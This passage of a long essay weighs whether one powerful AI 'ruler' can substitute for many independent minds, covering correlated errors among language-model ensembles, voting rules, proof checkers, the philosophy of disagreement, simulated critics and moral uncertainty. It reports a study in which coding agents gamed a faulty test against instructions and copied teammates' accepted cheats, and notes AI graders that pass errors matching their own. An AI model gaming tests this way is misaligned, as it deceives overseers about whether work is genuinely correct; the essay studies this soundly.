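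The same researchers simulated a job market in which every firm interviews its favourite quarter of the applicants. If twenty firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used an AI model picked at random from a set of twenty, about 20% got no interview. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job. But a ruler who lets any one of twenty AI evaluators fund an idea should likewise expect many ideas to get no funding.

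Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was less accurate than the best model, and models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The weaker models only partly explain the majority's lower accuracy, because 15 independent voters with the same average accuracy, about 75%, would have had a correct majority on about 98% of the questions.

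At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively have the knowledge to answer them but that voting can't recover the answers. This overstates the models' knowledge, because a model can also be right by guessing. The last column of the table gives the chance that at least one of the same number of random guessers would be right.

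| Test | Best model | Majority vote | At least one model right | At least one guesser right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs: 9 models, 3 options | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Colombian law: 15 models, 4 options | 90.5% | 84.3% | 98.4% | 98.7% |

In both tests, a group of guessers would include a right answer slightly more often than the models did. Having a right answer in the group is therefore of little use unless the ruler can tell which answer is right.

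### Similar ideas

The ruler may want new ideas instead of a verdict. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. Answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

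Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores are hard to interpret. Answers to unrelated questions score below 0.2, but two answers to the same question share a topic and a format, which can raise their score even when their ideas differ. In their own tests, 20–32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some of the similarity seems to be in the ideas. Of the twelve topics they tried, time also drew some of the least varied answers.

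Neither team collected answers from people for comparison. Kim and colleagues report that Wenger and Kenett did so for creative tasks in 2025 and found that models' answers resembled each other much more than people's did.

Models do produce some unusual ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80% of 750 new answers about time compared it to a river, but they counted 37 different comparisons altogether. Of these, 26 appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. A ruler looking for unusual flood schemes should probably ask each model for a list of schemes rather than a single one.

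### What makes errors less alike?

Different models make more independent mistakes than copies of one model do. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve work such as computer programs and maths solutions. The typical correlation between errors was close to 1 when they asked one model the same question repeatedly, and about 0.6 between models from different families.

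These figures are on a different scale from Kohli's. Li and Hai assume that each voter gives a case a hidden score and approves it if the score passes a cut-off. They estimate the correlation between these hidden scores. For voters who are right half the time, 0.6 on their scale is about 0.41 on Kohli's, so the two studies roughly agree.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, found a similar difference in tests of 13 small models. Copies of one model had correlations between 0.64 and 0.93, while the best-performing team of five models had 0.37. That team answered 83.2% of questions correctly, but its strongest member answered 86.8% correctly. Mixing models helped more with rough numerical estimates, where the average estimate of five models of similar size was more accurate than the best of them. Copies did badly on these questions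 because about 87% of a model's squared error was the same in every copy.

Among different models, having the same developer matters less than one might expect. On the first leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that sharing an architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about eight percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by about seven. On the second, sharing a developer added only two points. In Kohli's panel, models from the same family had a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different families, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, which have different developers.

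More accurate models make more similar errors, even when they have different developers and architectures. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the panel's effective number of votes fell to 1.93. A ruler who uses the most capable model from each company may therefore get less variety than one would expect from different companies.

Faulty answer keys could explain part of this. If the key is wrong, every model that knows the right answer appears to make the same mistake, and such questions make up a larger share of a good model's apparent errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič found implausible reference answers among their estimation questions. When they excluded 144 of the 529 questions as suspect, the correlation between different models' errors fell from 0.63 to 0.41. But they counted a question as suspect if the models' median estimate was more than a thousand times above or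 below the reference answer. That test also removes questions on which the models really were wrong together, so the true correlation probably lies between the two figures.

Asking models the same question in different ways has done little to improve their votes. Rewording the question, reordering the options and adding randomness all left Kohli's panel at about 2.2 effective votes. In one model that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested, more randomness made the copies' answers less alike but didn't improve their vote, because the extra answers were spread across different mistakes.

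The evidence on whether reasoning makes errors less similar is mixed. Copies of two models that reason before they answer had less similar errors than copies of the others, and gained more from voting. But when Kohli asked the nine different models to reason step by step, their correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46. Perhaps reasoning makes copies of one model approach a question in different ways but leads different models to the same plausible mistake.

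All these studies compare models that companies had already built. To find out whether differences in data, training method or architecture contribute most to models making separate mistakes, researchers would have to train models that differ in only one of these three.

### Better ways to count votes

If the ruler can't make the errors independent, a different voting rule may still help. Giving the more accurate models extra weight raised the accuracy of Kohli's panel only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Li and Hai did better by changing the number of votes needed for approval.

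They first show how little a bigger committee can achieve. If each voter is right with probability p, and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, then the error rate of a very large majority approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If p is 0.8 and ρ is 0.6, a single voter is wrong 20% of the time and a committee of any size is still wrong about 14% of the time.

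A simple majority vote also ignores how much more harm some mistakes do than others. If approving a weak embankment is much worse than rejecting a sound one, the ruler should require more than half the votes. When Li and Hai set the threshold according to the harm of each mistake and the models' error rates, the average loss on new questions fell from 60.25 to 52.50 on their scale. Accounting for the measured correlations reduced it further, to 50.77. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from considering harm, which would also help a committee whose members made independent mistakes. To set the threshold this way, the ruler needs past cases whose outcomes are known.

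Demanding unanimity isn't always the safest choice. Suppose each of seven advisers independently approves a sound design 80% of the time, so all seven approve about 21% of sound designs. Suppose also that a quarter of unsound designs have a flaw none of the seven can see, and that all seven approve those and reject the rest. Unsound designs are then more likely than sound ones to win unanimous approval, while any design approved six to one must be sound. Li and Hai show that unanimity can lose value in this way when errors are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones.

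Advisers can often disagree even when their majority is almost always right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often a panel will split, with at least two advisers on each side. If twenty independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet they split in about 61% of cases. When advisers are less than 80% accurate, a split becomes more likely than a correct majority as the panel grows. At 60% accuracy, this happens with six advisers.

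Too little disagreement can be a sign that models share mistakes. Kohli's nine models were all correct on 29% of the sentence pairs, whereas nine independent voters with the same average accuracy would all have been correct on about 3%. Easy pairs explain some of that difference. Still, when all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time.

### When agents see each other's work

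The models in these studies voted separately, but AI agents that work in teams often read what their teammates have done. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether bad behaviour spreads this way. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. They could submit correct code or report the fault, but the instructions forbade code designed to pass the faulty test.

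In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then let agents read a record of their teammates' code that labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

The record gave agents working code, but it also suggested that the system allowed cheating. To separate these effects, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, so apparent permission explained only part of the copying. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34% of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated.

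Cheating also spread without labels. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread of cheating in the networks. After three rounds, the cheating rate was 12% with warnings and 30% without them. Warnings were much less effective once the record contained an accepted cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite being warned. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem, but a new agent who took over with only their written notes was not much more likely to cheat than usual. A ruler might therefore replace sub-agents between tasks and keep them apart until each has given an answer.

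The model mattered too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than a GPT model did, so the ranking may depend on the task. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

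### Ten thousand agents and a checker

Copies of one model can still achieve a lot together when a reliable test can identify their successes. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents running on an unreleased model solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), they proved that the equations can "blow up", meaning that a flow can develop a singularity.

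Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account that the agents needed about 88 hours. It took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run that check, so nobody has to take OpenAI's word for the mathematics.

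With a checker, only one agent has to be right. Suppose each of 10,000 agents independently has a one in a thousand chance of finding a valid proof. About ten will succeed, and the chance that none does is about one in 22,000. The other 9,990 would outvote those ten, but a checker can identify the valid proofs.

Shared errors still reduce how many problems the group can solve. Suppose all the agents have a blind spot that makes half of all problems impossible for them, and each agent has a one in 500 chance of solving any problem in the other half. Each agent's average chance is the same as before, but the group solves only half the problems. For the impossible half, the ruler gets no proof instead of a false one, and so knows that the question is still open. By contrast, a majority vote among agents that share a blind spot gives a wrong answer that looks like any other answer.

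Fortuna and Bertalanič state that as copies of one model are added, the accuracy of a vote approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most common answer. If a perfect checker picks the answer instead, accuracy approaches the share on which the model has any chance of being right. On school maths problems, a single copy was right 34% of the time, and voting among thirty copies barely changed that, but at least one of the thirty was right on 54% of the problems. These problems ask for a number instead of offering options, so lucky guesses explain much less of the 54% than they could in the Colombian test.

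We can't tell from the Navier–Stokes proof how many agents were needed or how much their approaches differed. The source of the approach is also disputed. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Levent Alpöge were using a specific method on a related one. OpenAI denies this. If the method came from outside, the result is weaker evidence that copies can find new ideas by themselves.

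A checker also has to be free of the errors it is supposed to catch. Vaid's faulty test, for example, rewarded the cheats and rejected correct code. Another AI model may make the same mistakes as the models it checks. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it passed wrong answers that matched its own, and so overrated models less accurate than itself. A ruler who asks a sixth model to check the work of five others risks the same problem.

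## Is a simulated disagreement as good a reason for doubt as a real one?

Suppose a sub-agent playing an experienced engineer tells the ruler that the embankment will fail. If a real engineer came to that conclusion, the ruler would have some reason to worry even before hearing the engineer's argument. Philosophers disagree about why the conclusion alone is a reason to worry, and their answers affect whether a simulated engineer can give the ruler the same reason.

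### Why disagreement is evidence

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five people splitting a restaurant bill. One diner works out in her head that each of them owes $43, and her friend gets $45. The two have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right as often as the other. Neither is tired, and neither has drunk more than the other. At least one of them has made a mistake, and nothing suggests which one, so Christensen thinks the diner should become about as confident in $45 as in $43.

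Philosophers call people epistemic peers when they have equally good evidence and are equally good at judging it. On a conciliatory view, someone who finds that a peer disagrees should move towards the peer's opinion. If a diner and her friend are peers and get different answers when they work out a bill, the diner should become less confident in her sum even though it still looks right to her. She knew beforehand that it would look right, and she would have agreed then that if their answers differed, either of them was equally likely to be wrong. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that we should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as our own. Otherwise we could come to think ourselves better judges than our peers just by noting how often they disagree with us. A diner who always assumed that her friend was wrong would come to believe that she was the more reliable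 of the two, even if she had never checked whose answers were correct.

Conciliation allows a person to dismiss some disagreements. If the friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, the diner could have ignored her. Christensen's rule is to judge who is more likely to be wrong without relying on the reasoning in dispute. Comparing a share with the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend evidently hasn't done it.

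Thomas Kelly, by contrast, at first argued in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) that another person's dissent threatens my belief only if that person has good reasons that I have failed to appreciate. He imagined two worlds in which philosophers have the same arguments about a puzzle. In one they are evenly divided, and in the other they all happen to accept the same answer. Kelly thought a student should be equally confident of that answer in both worlds, because the arguments are the same.

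Christensen replies that Kelly's view would let the diner keep her full confidence in $43 even if seventeen expert calculators all got $45. That seems irrational even if she is right, because she can't tell that she is from her own reasoning alone. Likewise, a doctor who has taken a drug that makes 99% of people miscalculate doses should have a colleague check the prescription, even if the doctor is in the 1% it doesn't affect. Kelly later moved to a middle position in *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence* (2010), where he holds that the reasonable response depends on both the original evidence and the disagreement.

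### The tyrant's victims

Kelly's early paper also contains a harder problem for conciliatory views. Whether anyone actually disagrees with us can depend on events unrelated to who is right, such as a tyrant killing everyone who would have disagreed.

In *Conciliationism and Merely Possible Disagreement*, Barnett and Li imagine a tyrant who can see the future and executes the 1,000 people who would have come to believe a certain claim. The 1,000 survivors all reject the claim, and they know exactly what the tyrant did. If the claim is that an embankment will fail, the executions have not made the embankment any stronger. The question is as open as it would have been if the victims had lived, so the survivors' agreement should give them little confidence. Disagreement that never happened therefore seems to count as evidence.

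But if all possible disagreement counted, we would have to give up nearly all our beliefs, because somebody could disagree about almost anything. Christensen answers that possible disagreement shows only that we are fallible, which we already knew, while actual disagreement makes it more likely that we have erred this time. This explains why the diner needn't worry about a friend who merely could have said $45, but not why the survivors should worry, since nobody alive disagrees with them.

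One way to decide which possible disagreements count is by how easily they could have come about. Barnett and Li list Brandon Carey among the philosophers who give merely possible disagreement little or no weight, but in 2013 Carey and Jonathan Matheson proposed that it counts when it is "nearby", meaning that in many situations only slightly different from ours, most people would have held another opinion. This test gives the right result if the tyrant could easily have left people alone. The test is harder to apply when we can't tell how different the world would have to be for opinion to change.

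Nathan Ballantyne thinks that much possible disagreement is close enough to matter. In *Counterfactual Philosophers* (2014), he argues that we may have to abandon some of our philosophical views once we consider all the people who might have been philosophers today, such as those who died young and those who would have been good at philosophy but chose other careers. In *Is there a problem of counterfactual philosophers?* (2012), Pigliucci reports a talk in which Ballantyne limited the argument to critics who share our methods. Ballantyne said that if a group of these critics had examined our best arguments, they would very likely have found good reasons for us to change our minds.

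One could reply that other missing philosophers would have defended us, but according to Fantl's (2020) review of Ballantyne's book *Knowing Our Limits*, Ballantyne answers that we would still be unsure which side was right. Fantl thinks we can sometimes keep a belief anyway. Someone who can't find the error in a trick proof that 2 equals 1 can be confident that there is one, because everything else she knows counts against the conclusion. This gives little help to a ruler deciding about an embankment, whose other evidence is much weaker.

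Pigliucci's own response is "so what?" The missing philosophers don't exist and we can't find out what they would have argued, so we can only go on answering the critics we have. A mind that could simulate people who were never born might be able to do more, but it would first need to know which imaginary opinions deserve any weight.

### Which opinions make a fair sample?

Barnett and Li think the important question about an opinion, real or imaginary, is how we came by it. They imagine a warehouse with a million coins. Each has the same claim on one side and its denial on the other, and is more likely to land with the true side up. Nobody can flip a coin more than once, but flipping many coins gives good evidence about the claim.

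Suppose a tyrant destroys every coin that is about to land on the denial. The coins that do land all support the claim, but anyone who knows about the tyrant should also count the destroyed ones. By contrast, noticing that an unflipped coin could land on the denial provides no evidence about the claim, because that is possible however strongly the coin favours the claim.

Real disagreement can be uninformative for the same reason. Suppose a million students take a test, and each has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly. One of them asks the teacher whether anyone disagreed with her answer, and the teacher lists a hundred students who did. She learns nothing from the list, because about 100,000 students will have answered incorrectly, so the teacher could have made such a list even if her answer was correct. But if she asks the student in the next seat and they disagree, she should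 have more doubt about her answer. If there are only two possible answers and the students make independent errors, her chance of being right falls from 90% to 50%.

Barnett and Li therefore propose a test for any method of collecting opinions. A method is good to the extent that an opinion it selects is about as likely to favour the claim as an arbitrary peer's opinion. Asking the next student passes the test, whereas asking the teacher for a list of dissenters fails. Counting the tyrant's victims also passes, because leaving them out would make the survivors' view look more popular than it would have been had the victims lived. Imagining that someone might disagree fails, because we choose the opinion first and then invent someone to hold it.

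This proposal handles the tyrant case better than the others do, and it doesn't require measuring how close a possibility is. But it works so well there partly because the survivors know how each victim would have judged. A singleton that has prevented rivals from arising doesn't know what they would have thought, so the lack of opposition in its territory is poor evidence that it is right. Simulating the missing rivals can make up for this only if the simulations are accurate.

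### A critic's argument and a critic's testimony

A critic can give the ruler an argument, such as that the clay under the north bank will slip when wet. The critic can also give testimony, meaning the fact that someone with their knowledge and judgement came to this conclusion.

The ruler can test the clay regardless of whether the argument came from a real engineer, a sub-agent or a dream. Even the most biased choice of critics does no harm here, because a sub-agent told to attack the embankment may look harder for weaknesses than an impartial one would. Simulated critics can therefore supply arguments as good as anyone's, if they think of them.

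Testimony depends much more on who gives it. If the ruler orders a sub-agent to oppose the embankment, the sub-agent will oppose it however safe it is. Its opposition is therefore like the teacher's list, and is no evidence that the embankment is unsafe. The ruler can still learn a little from the strength of the objections, because if a capable critic finds only feeble ones, that is some evidence that no strong ones exist.

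A simulated critic that isn't told what to conclude might give real testimony, if the ruler has reason to think it would answer as a reliable outsider would. People already do something similar when they ask themselves what an absent expert would say. Elga describes an extreme form, in which we treat an adviser as a "guru" and believe whatever we expect she would believe if she had our extra evidence. This rule is sensible when the adviser is much wiser than we are, but anyone who follows it is trusting their own prediction of her answer.

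### Critics with the ruler's blind spot

Such predictions are least reliable when the ruler most needs them. Christensen points out that if we have misjudged some evidence, we are "overwhelmingly likely" to make the same mistake when we predict how a rational peer would judge it.

Suppose the ruler blames seepage for the collapse of the old embankments, when the cause was animal burrows. It simulates ten engineers, gives each the training it thinks engineers have, and asks whether deeper foundations would solve the problem. The ten argue about clay, gravel and cost, and several change their minds, but they all end up approving deeper foundations. None mentions burrows, because the ruler's idea of what engineers know doesn't include them. A real engineer who grew up beside the river might have brought them up.

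An example with invented numbers shows how little the ruler has learned. Suppose the ruler and a real engineer each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions about embankments correctly, and their errors are independent. The chance that the ruler is right rises from 80% to about 94% if the engineer agrees, and falls to 50% if the engineer disagrees.

A simulated engineer might instead give the ruler's own answer 95% of the time, whether that answer is right or wrong. Its agreement is then as likely when the ruler is wrong as when the ruler is right, and the same is true of its disagreement, so neither should move the ruler's confidence from 80%. Ten simulated engineers who agree because they all start from the ruler's beliefs add no evidence either. If the ruler treated them as real engineers with independent errors, it would put the chance that it and all ten engineers were wrong at about one in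 four million, when the actual chance is still one in five.

The ruler could easily miss this by checking only how often the simulation is right overall. The simulated engineer is right 77% of the time, almost as often as the real one. But on the questions that the ruler gets wrong, the real engineer is right 80% of the time and the simulated one only 5%. To find out whether a simulation can provide testimony, the ruler should therefore test it on questions that the ruler has previously got wrong and whose answers were not used to build it. The same caution applies to digital twins.

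The ruler may also make a good simulation worse by correcting it. Suppose one of the ten engineers mentions badgers. If the ruler is sure that the problem is seepage, it may decide that no competent engineer would worry about badgers, treat the answer as a fault and rerun the simulation. This is what the tyrant did to the coins, and it breaks Christensen's rule, because the ruler is using its opinion about the embankment to judge whether a critic of that opinion is reliable. If the ruler keeps only the simulations whose answers it finds sensible, their agreement is no evidence, and the ruler ought to count the ones it threw away.

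### How faithful should a simulation be?

The ruler could try to avoid the blind spot by simulating particular people in much greater detail. It could reproduce how one engineer reasons, including her memories of the river and her distrust of official reports, rather than what engineers generally think. A detailed enough copy might mention burrows, which the ruler had never thought of. But the ruler would have to get the details about her from somewhere, and if she is alive, asking her would often be simpler.

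A simulation this detailed might also have experiences and interests of its own. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warns of "mind crime". To learn about human psychology, a machine might create simulated people detailed enough to be conscious, expose them to different situations and destroy them once it could learn nothing more from them. Since a computer could run vast numbers of them, the harm could be immense.

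A crude simulation mostly repeats what the ruler already believes, while one faithful enough to speak for an absent person may have moral claims against the ruler. Some programs may avoid both problems. A program can forecast floods better than the ruler does without resembling a person, and its record would give the ruler reason to consider its forecasts. A simulation might also reason like a particular engineer and feel nothing, since nobody knows how much detail a simulation needs before it becomes conscious. The risk of creating a conscious simulation seems greatest when a critic's judgement depends on what her life has been like. A simulation of a mother who objects to leaving the valley where she buried her child may be accurate only if something in it resembles grief.

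If such critics have moral claims, the ruler can't treat them as disposable. It might owe them continued existence or decent conditions, even after they give an unwelcome answer. A ruler that honoured those claims would give up some control over its sub-agents, which would make them a little more like independent deliberators.

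## Do these arguments hold for moral questions that no one can check?

Most of the arguments for diversity assume that somebody can eventually recognise a right answer, so they may not carry over to ethics. The ruler's choice between an embankment and moving the towns is partly a question of fact, and the next great flood will show whether the embankment holds. But the ruler must also decide how many families it may force from their homes to save one life, and nobody can check that decision by waiting for a flood.

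### Is there a right answer to vote on?

Epistemic arguments for democracy hold that democracies are good at reaching correct decisions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls jury theorems the technical core of these arguments. They require one option to be correct regardless of what the voters decide. Moral realists think moral questions have correct answers of this kind. They say that if slavery is wrong, it would be wrong even in a society where everyone approved of it.

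Hawthorne's *Voting in Search of the Public Good* argues that at least some votes are meant to find out which policy would best promote the public good, and supports this with two robust versions of the theorem. Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann's 2018 book *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* argues that real democracies often meet the theorem's conditions. Voters need only be slightly better than chance. Goodin and Spiekermann find it hard to see how voters in general could do worse than chance, since people who knew nothing would vote at random.

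David Estlund had already argued that prejudices such as racism and sexism can push many people towards the same wrong option and leave them less reliable than a coin flip. If their errors were otherwise independent, a large parliament of such voters would almost always be wrong.

Disagreement between countries is another reason for doubt. Two parliaments that were each right 99% of the time would nearly always agree when they faced the same question, but real parliaments have made opposite decisions about euthanasia, drugs and same-sex marriage. Circumstances can justify some differences, since a heavily indebted country may be right to reject spending that a rich one should approve. It is much harder to believe that banning same-sex marriage is right in one country and wrong in its neighbor. Defenders of the theorem can reply that democracies are slowly converging, as more of them allow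 such marriages. But nationalism has also spread from country to country, so convergence isn't necessarily progress.

None of this shows that moral questions lack right answers. Singh points out that philosophers also disagree about whether moral truths exist. If lasting disagreement among experts were enough to refute moral realism, similar reasoning would also refute its denial. A more modest conclusion is that voters in the same country tend to make the same moral mistakes. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's revised theorem, extra voters don't help with questions that mislead most people. If a question misleads everyone raised in one culture, a ruler would learn more from a few foreigners than from another million citizens.

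### Biases without an answer key

Some biases may be common to people everywhere. Duettmann (2023), in *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium*, mentions the neglect of stepchildren, which some psychologists trace to evolution, though others contest the evidence. Consulting people from other cultures would not help correct a bias that everyone shares. Culture adds other biases, and Duettmann warns that an AI trained on today's popular culture would pick up its racism.

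Researchers could measure the shared bias of players in the casino contest because they knew how many objects were in the container. Nobody can do this for moral judgements. Suppose a large group splits about nine to one on each of a hundred moral questions. The votes would look the same whether its members were right 90% of the time or 10% of the time. Dietrich suggested that people who noticed they were usually wrong could reverse their judgements, but here they would never notice. Alvin Goldman's 2010 use of the jury theorem to defend philosophers' reliance on intuitions faces the same difficulty.

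Moral reasoners lack the shared ranking that Hong and Page's searchers rely on, but they can partly replace it by testing principles against cases. Someone may think that we should maximise average well-being until a critic points out that, on this view, the birth of a happy child makes the world worse if everyone else is even happier. She can judge that objection for herself, whoever thought of it, so a varied group helps to find objections. But another person may hear the same objection and keep the principle, so testing principles against cases doesn't always produce agreement.

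Kitcher's prize also depends on agreement, because a ruler can't reward the discoverer of a moral truth unless people recognise the discovery. Weighting experts by their record is riskier still, because when no one can check moral verdicts, the record reflects only how often each expert agreed with the ruler. If the ruler halves an expert's weight whenever it thinks her verdict is wrong, then after ten disputes an expert who always agreed with it will have 1,024 times the weight of one who never did.

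A single mind could choose advisers who reason in ways that work well in subjects with checkable answers, such as physics. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) asks why this should work for moral questions. Simplicity may be a virtue in a scientific theory because the truth about nature is often simple, but that gives us no particular reason to expect the truth about what matters to be simple.

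### A parliament of moral theories

A ruler that can't find out which moral theory is right still has to act. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops a suggestion that Bostrom first made in 2006. The ruler imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the ruler thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and the ruler does what they choose.

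Suppose the ruler has 60% credence in a theory that counts only lives saved, and 40% in a theory that treats forcing people from their homes as a grave wrong. The delegates for each theory give each of three plans a score out of ten.

| Plan | Lives (60 delegates) | Homes (40 delegates) |
|---|---|---|
| Move every town | 10 | 0 |
| Build the embankment | 2 | 10 |
| Move only the lowest streets | 8 | 7 |

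In an ordinary majority vote, the Lives delegates could ignore the others and move every town. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates expect a lottery, in which a plan's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. If everyone votes for their favourite, moving every town has a 60% chance and the embankment has a 40% chance. The Lives delegates' expected rating of the outcome is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, and the Homes delegates' is 4. The Lives delegates rate moving only the lowest streets at 8 and the Homes delegates rate it at 7, so both have a reason to vote for it.

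The ruler lets the delegates bargain in the belief that the lottery will decide, but then adopts whichever plan gets the most votes, because the lottery might pick a plan that almost nobody wanted. Newberry and Ord admit that the members of a real parliament would soon realize there was no lottery, but the ruler can stipulate that its imaginary delegates don't.

The simpler method of following whichever theory seems most likely can give different results depending on how the theories are divided. Suppose someone is 90% sure of utilitarianism, the theory that we should produce as much well-being as possible, and divides that credence equally between ten versions of it. Each version gets 9%, so the person would follow a rival theory with 10%. In the parliament, the ninety utilitarian delegates can still vote together.

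Another method is to average the ratings, weighted by credence. This also favours moving only the lowest streets, but it needs a common scale, and a theory on which the stakes are enormous can determine the result. If the Homes ratings were all a thousand times higher, the embankment would win even if the ruler had only 1% credence in that theory. Higher ratings don't give a theory more delegates in the parliament.

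Compromise may still require negotiation. In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. Forty of the delegates in her parliament care only about human welfare and want the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. Thirty also care about pigs, ten care about clams as well, and twenty think eating pork is forbidden. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose lentil curry, since nobody strongly objects to it. But curry is the last choice of the forty, and the thirty would prefer linguine with clams. The ten who care about clams would have to win over other delegates, perhaps by promising their votes on another issue.

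Delegates have more to trade when they consider many decisions together, but nobody could work out the result of a single vote on every choice in a lifetime. If the delegates make each decision separately, they may prefer the embankment to the move, the move to a third plan, and the third plan to the embankment. Newberry and Ord also concede that finding the best rules for the parliament may be about as hard as finding the ideal form of government.

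When the ruler is dividing up money, it may not need a parliament. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss splitting donations between charities in proportion to one's credence in the theories that recommend them. Philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. But the ruler can't split a choice that is all or nothing, such as whether to build an embankment.

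The parliament shows that one mind can protect minority views from its own favourite theory. But the ruler's credences determine the seats, so a theory it has never considered gets no delegates. If the Homes delegates become a nuisance, the ruler may also persuade itself that their theory was never very plausible, and they will lose their seats even though the families who hold that view still live by the river.

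### Asking better versions of ourselves

The ruler could try to improve its current values instead of bargaining between them. People often want things because they have their facts wrong, like someone who reaches for a glass of bleach because she thinks it is water. Several philosophers have therefore proposed that what is good for a person is whatever a fully informed and rational version of her would advise.

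In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested something similar as a starting point for a very powerful machine. It would work out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "had grown up farther together". The machine would follow the wishes that people converged on.

An essay on the forum LessWrong, co-written by the pseudonymous crazy88, tests this idea against objections that the philosopher David Sobel raised in 1994. One objection is that a person has many ideal versions, since her outlook changes over time, and they may give conflicting advice. Another is that a version who had experienced a far better life might decide that the real person would be better off dead.

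The essay responds by proposing a parliament in which simulated versions of a person, each developed along a different path, vote and trade. This offers a way to combine their conflicting advice, but it does less to address the second objection. The essay adds that if most of the possible paths would drive the person insane, a random selection could produce a parliament of insane members. The simulated members might also have moral claims of their own.

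In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to state such a goal precisely. Indirect normativity is Bostrom's term for giving a machine a way to find out what to value instead of a list of values. In Christiano's version, the machine adopts whatever values a simulated human would settle on after reflecting in an imaginary world with vast resources. Christiano thought this was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results, though he didn't consider it an adequate solution.

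According to *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, this leaves all the hard work to the simulated people. The essay suggests that researchers instead identify how humans make decisions and then improve that procedure by its own standards. *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* also raises the worry that a simulated person brings her biases with her. She might never escape her moral blind spots, or such strange surroundings might slowly drive her mad. She might also end up with values that have little to do with her original ones.

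Carlsmith doubts that any one process of reflection is the ideal one. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but turns altruists who read it into egoists. Should an altruist's ideal self have read it? She would now call its effect brainwashing, but after reading it she would say it had opened her eyes. If there were independent moral facts, one of these judgements could be closer to them. But on the view Carlsmith is discussing, her ideal self's attitudes determine what is valuable for her, and we can't use those attitudes to decide which self is ideal.

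Adding more reasoners doesn't settle moral questions that no one can check. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years, with ten more checking every step. Someone could always ask for a hundred copies, or for another team to check the checkers. If the copies vote, they need a voting rule, and they can't use the best rule to choose the best rule, because they don't yet know which rule that is. The copies' approval of the process isn't enough either, because successful brainwashing also leaves people glad that it happened.

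Carlsmith accepts that a person's possible selves may agree about some things. Hardly any of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks, for example, so doing so would probably be a mistake for that person. On harder questions, he suggests treating imagined selves, or a civilisation of them, as advisers, though the person still has to choose which of them to trust.

### Does agreement between different people mean more?

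Suppose ten copies of the ruler reflect for a thousand years and agree that the towns should move, and a meeting of farmers, engineers, priests and foreigners reaches the same conclusion. The meeting's agreement seems to mean more, because its members started with more varied views.

The jury theorem supports this if the members of the meeting make independent errors. Ten copies that always agree are no more reliable than one.

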